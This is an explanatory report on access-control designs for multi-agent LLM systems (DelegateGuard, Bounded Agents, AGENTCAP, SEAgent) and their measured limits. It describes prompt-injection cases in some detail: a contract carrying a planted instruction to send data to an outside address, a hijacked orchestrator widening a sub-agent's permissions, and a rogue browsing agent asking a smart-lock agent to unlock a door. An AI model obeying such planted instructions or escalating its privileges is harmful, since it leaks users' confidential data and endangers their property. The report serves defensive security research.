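Popular agent frameworks leave developers to narrow permissions themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks had a built-in way to reduce an agent's permissions when another agent delegates work to it. Both researchers work for a company that sells such controls.

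One remedy borrows from macaroons, which are access tokens whose holders can add restrictions but cannot remove them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a token for a Google Drive server that grants read-only access to one project folder.

DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same principle to agents that hand work to one another. Software outside the models keeps a record of each permission. The record names the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how many more times agents may delegate the work. In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent:

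| Holder | Purpose | Operations | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Any | Anything the account allows | Anywhere |
| Orchestrator | Summarise the contract | Read, rewrite, send, delegate | The user and internal systems |
| Formatting agent | Format the summary | Rewrite, send | The user |

The contract contains a planted instruction to send its restrictive clauses to an outside web address. If the formatting agent tries to send them, the software blocks the attempt because the address isn't among the agent's permitted destinations. If a hijacked orchestrator tries to add the address to the formatting agent's permission, the software blocks the creation of that permission.

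The permission settles who may act and where data may go, but it can't show what the text contains. That requires a label at each step:

| Step | What the permission settles | What the label has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reads the contract | It may read this kind of data | The text is confidential |
| The orchestrator writes a summary | Nothing, since no data leaves | The summary is confidential too |
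| The formatting agent receives the summary | Its permission is no broader than the orchestrator's | The summary is still confidential |
| The formatting agent sends the result | It may send to this destination for this purpose | The result contains only data it may send there |

DelegateGuard compares labels with permissions, but it relies on other software to keep the labels attached as agents rewrite the text. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests of adaptive attacks, the untrusted agent declared which labels its data carried, so it could omit one. FIDES or LIO could keep the labels attached by labelling everything the agent writes after reading the contract.

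Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even when the labels are correct. Suppose an agent is allowed to post a certain kind of data where outsiders can see it, such as in a public code review. A check that ignores the content receives the same agent, purpose, operation, label and destination whether the comment is harmless or contains a secret, so it must allow both or block both. A filter that looked for the secret text stopped every leak in their tests, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks.

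DelegateGuard blocked the 45 basic attacks and allowed all their harmless counterparts. Blocking the attacks mainly confirms that the code works, since each one involved something the permission plainly excluded. In longer conversations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced the number of leaking workflows from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 9 leaked through public code-review comments.

### Cancelling work that is already in a queue

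After a user cancels a task, a sub-agent may still have part of it queued. DelegateGuard revokes the cancelled permission and every permission derived from it, and checks the whole chain again before an action runs. It blocked all five attempts to finish cancelled work. A fixed list of destinations blocked none of them, because the destinations hadn't changed. A label alone would not help either, because cancelling the task doesn't make the data more secret.

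Revocation can't take back text that a sub-agent has already received. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can keep a saved result after losing access to its source, so the saved copy needs its own label. They also describe VERA, a system for agents that work for several others at once. In VERA, cancelling one chain of permissions doesn't remove a shared agent's access as long as another independent chain is valid.

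### Forbidding combinations of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a record of what has already happened in the session. Each permission has four parts: resources *R*, types of action *A*, classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the parent's permission with the limits of the sub-agent's role:

(*R₁* ∩ *R₂*, *A₁* ∩ *A₂*, *D₁* ∩ *D₂*, *X₁* ∪ *X₂*)

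If the orchestrator may read contracts and invoices, and the formatting role covers contracts and templates, the formatting agent may read only contracts. It also inherits every ban that applied to the orchestrator. Sessions also have budgets, such as a limit on irreversible actions, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's budget. Muruaga proves that under these rules a compromised sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could, though it may reach just as much if the designer doesn't narrow its access.

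A typical ban prohibits sending an external message after reading confidential data. It works as a coarse label on the whole session because it applies regardless of the message's content or which agent sends it, so it should stop an attack like OMNI-LEAK.

Muruaga's proof that bans prevent forbidden outcomes holds only if the list of bans is complete and the software checks actions one at a time. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but after Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. A declared task that needs both actions in a banned pair can also override the ban. A user who asks an agent to email a confidential report to a client may therefore lose that protection, although the limits on resources still apply. An attacker can read data in one session and send it in another,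 because the record covers only one session.

Muruaga tested the system without relying on the model to resist attacks, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. The controls reduced data theft from 75–100% to zero, destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and other manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In separate tests on AgentDojo, the controls lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 if a simulated person approved high-impact actions. The evidence on delegation comes from 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight hops, not from live agents.

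Bans on combinations can't stop an attack that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's attacks of this kind still succeeded. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses such attacks by restricting a call and also labelling its arguments. In its banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's request. An account number planted in a transaction record would fail this check. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or InjecAgent. But the check would also block payment of a real bill if the payee's name appeared only in an untrusted file, so it has the same problem with banking tasks as FIDES.

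### Central rules for tools and paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent, a design based on mandatory access control. Central rules apply to every agent, and agents don't pass permissions to one another. Each tool has five fixed attributes: what it acts on; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its results are trustworthy; and whether they are personal. SEAgent builds a graph of calls and messages between agents. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the path leading to that tool matches a forbidden pattern.

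In one attack, a user installs a web-browsing agent from an unverified source. The agent's hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door, which the smart-lock agent has permission to do. SEAgent blocks this because one of its rules forbids an unverified agent from reaching any tool of more than low sensitivity, even through a trusted agent. DelegateGuard should also block it, because permission to search the web wouldn't include unlocking doors.

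SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo, where 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. It raised only two false alarms on a set of ordinary tool-using tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant instructions there that SEAgent would treat as trusted.

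SEAgent assigns attributes to each tool rather than to each result, so a mail-reading tool gives the same label to a message from the user's manager and one from a stranger. It also allows any action that matches no rule. Under the four rules Ji and colleagues tested, the mail assistant could still leak the reset code through a web address, because the rule on untrusted content covers only tools that write or execute, and the rule on personal data covers only sending email. Designers can add rules, but only for routes they have thought of.

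Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence against the smart-lock attack in a single case. They turned off the policies in their larger multi-agent test because the simulated tools had no real data behind them, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would block useful cooperation. For example, if the booking tool counted as more than low sensitivity, the rule that protects the front door would also stop the browsing agent from asking another agent to book a table at a restaurant it had found.
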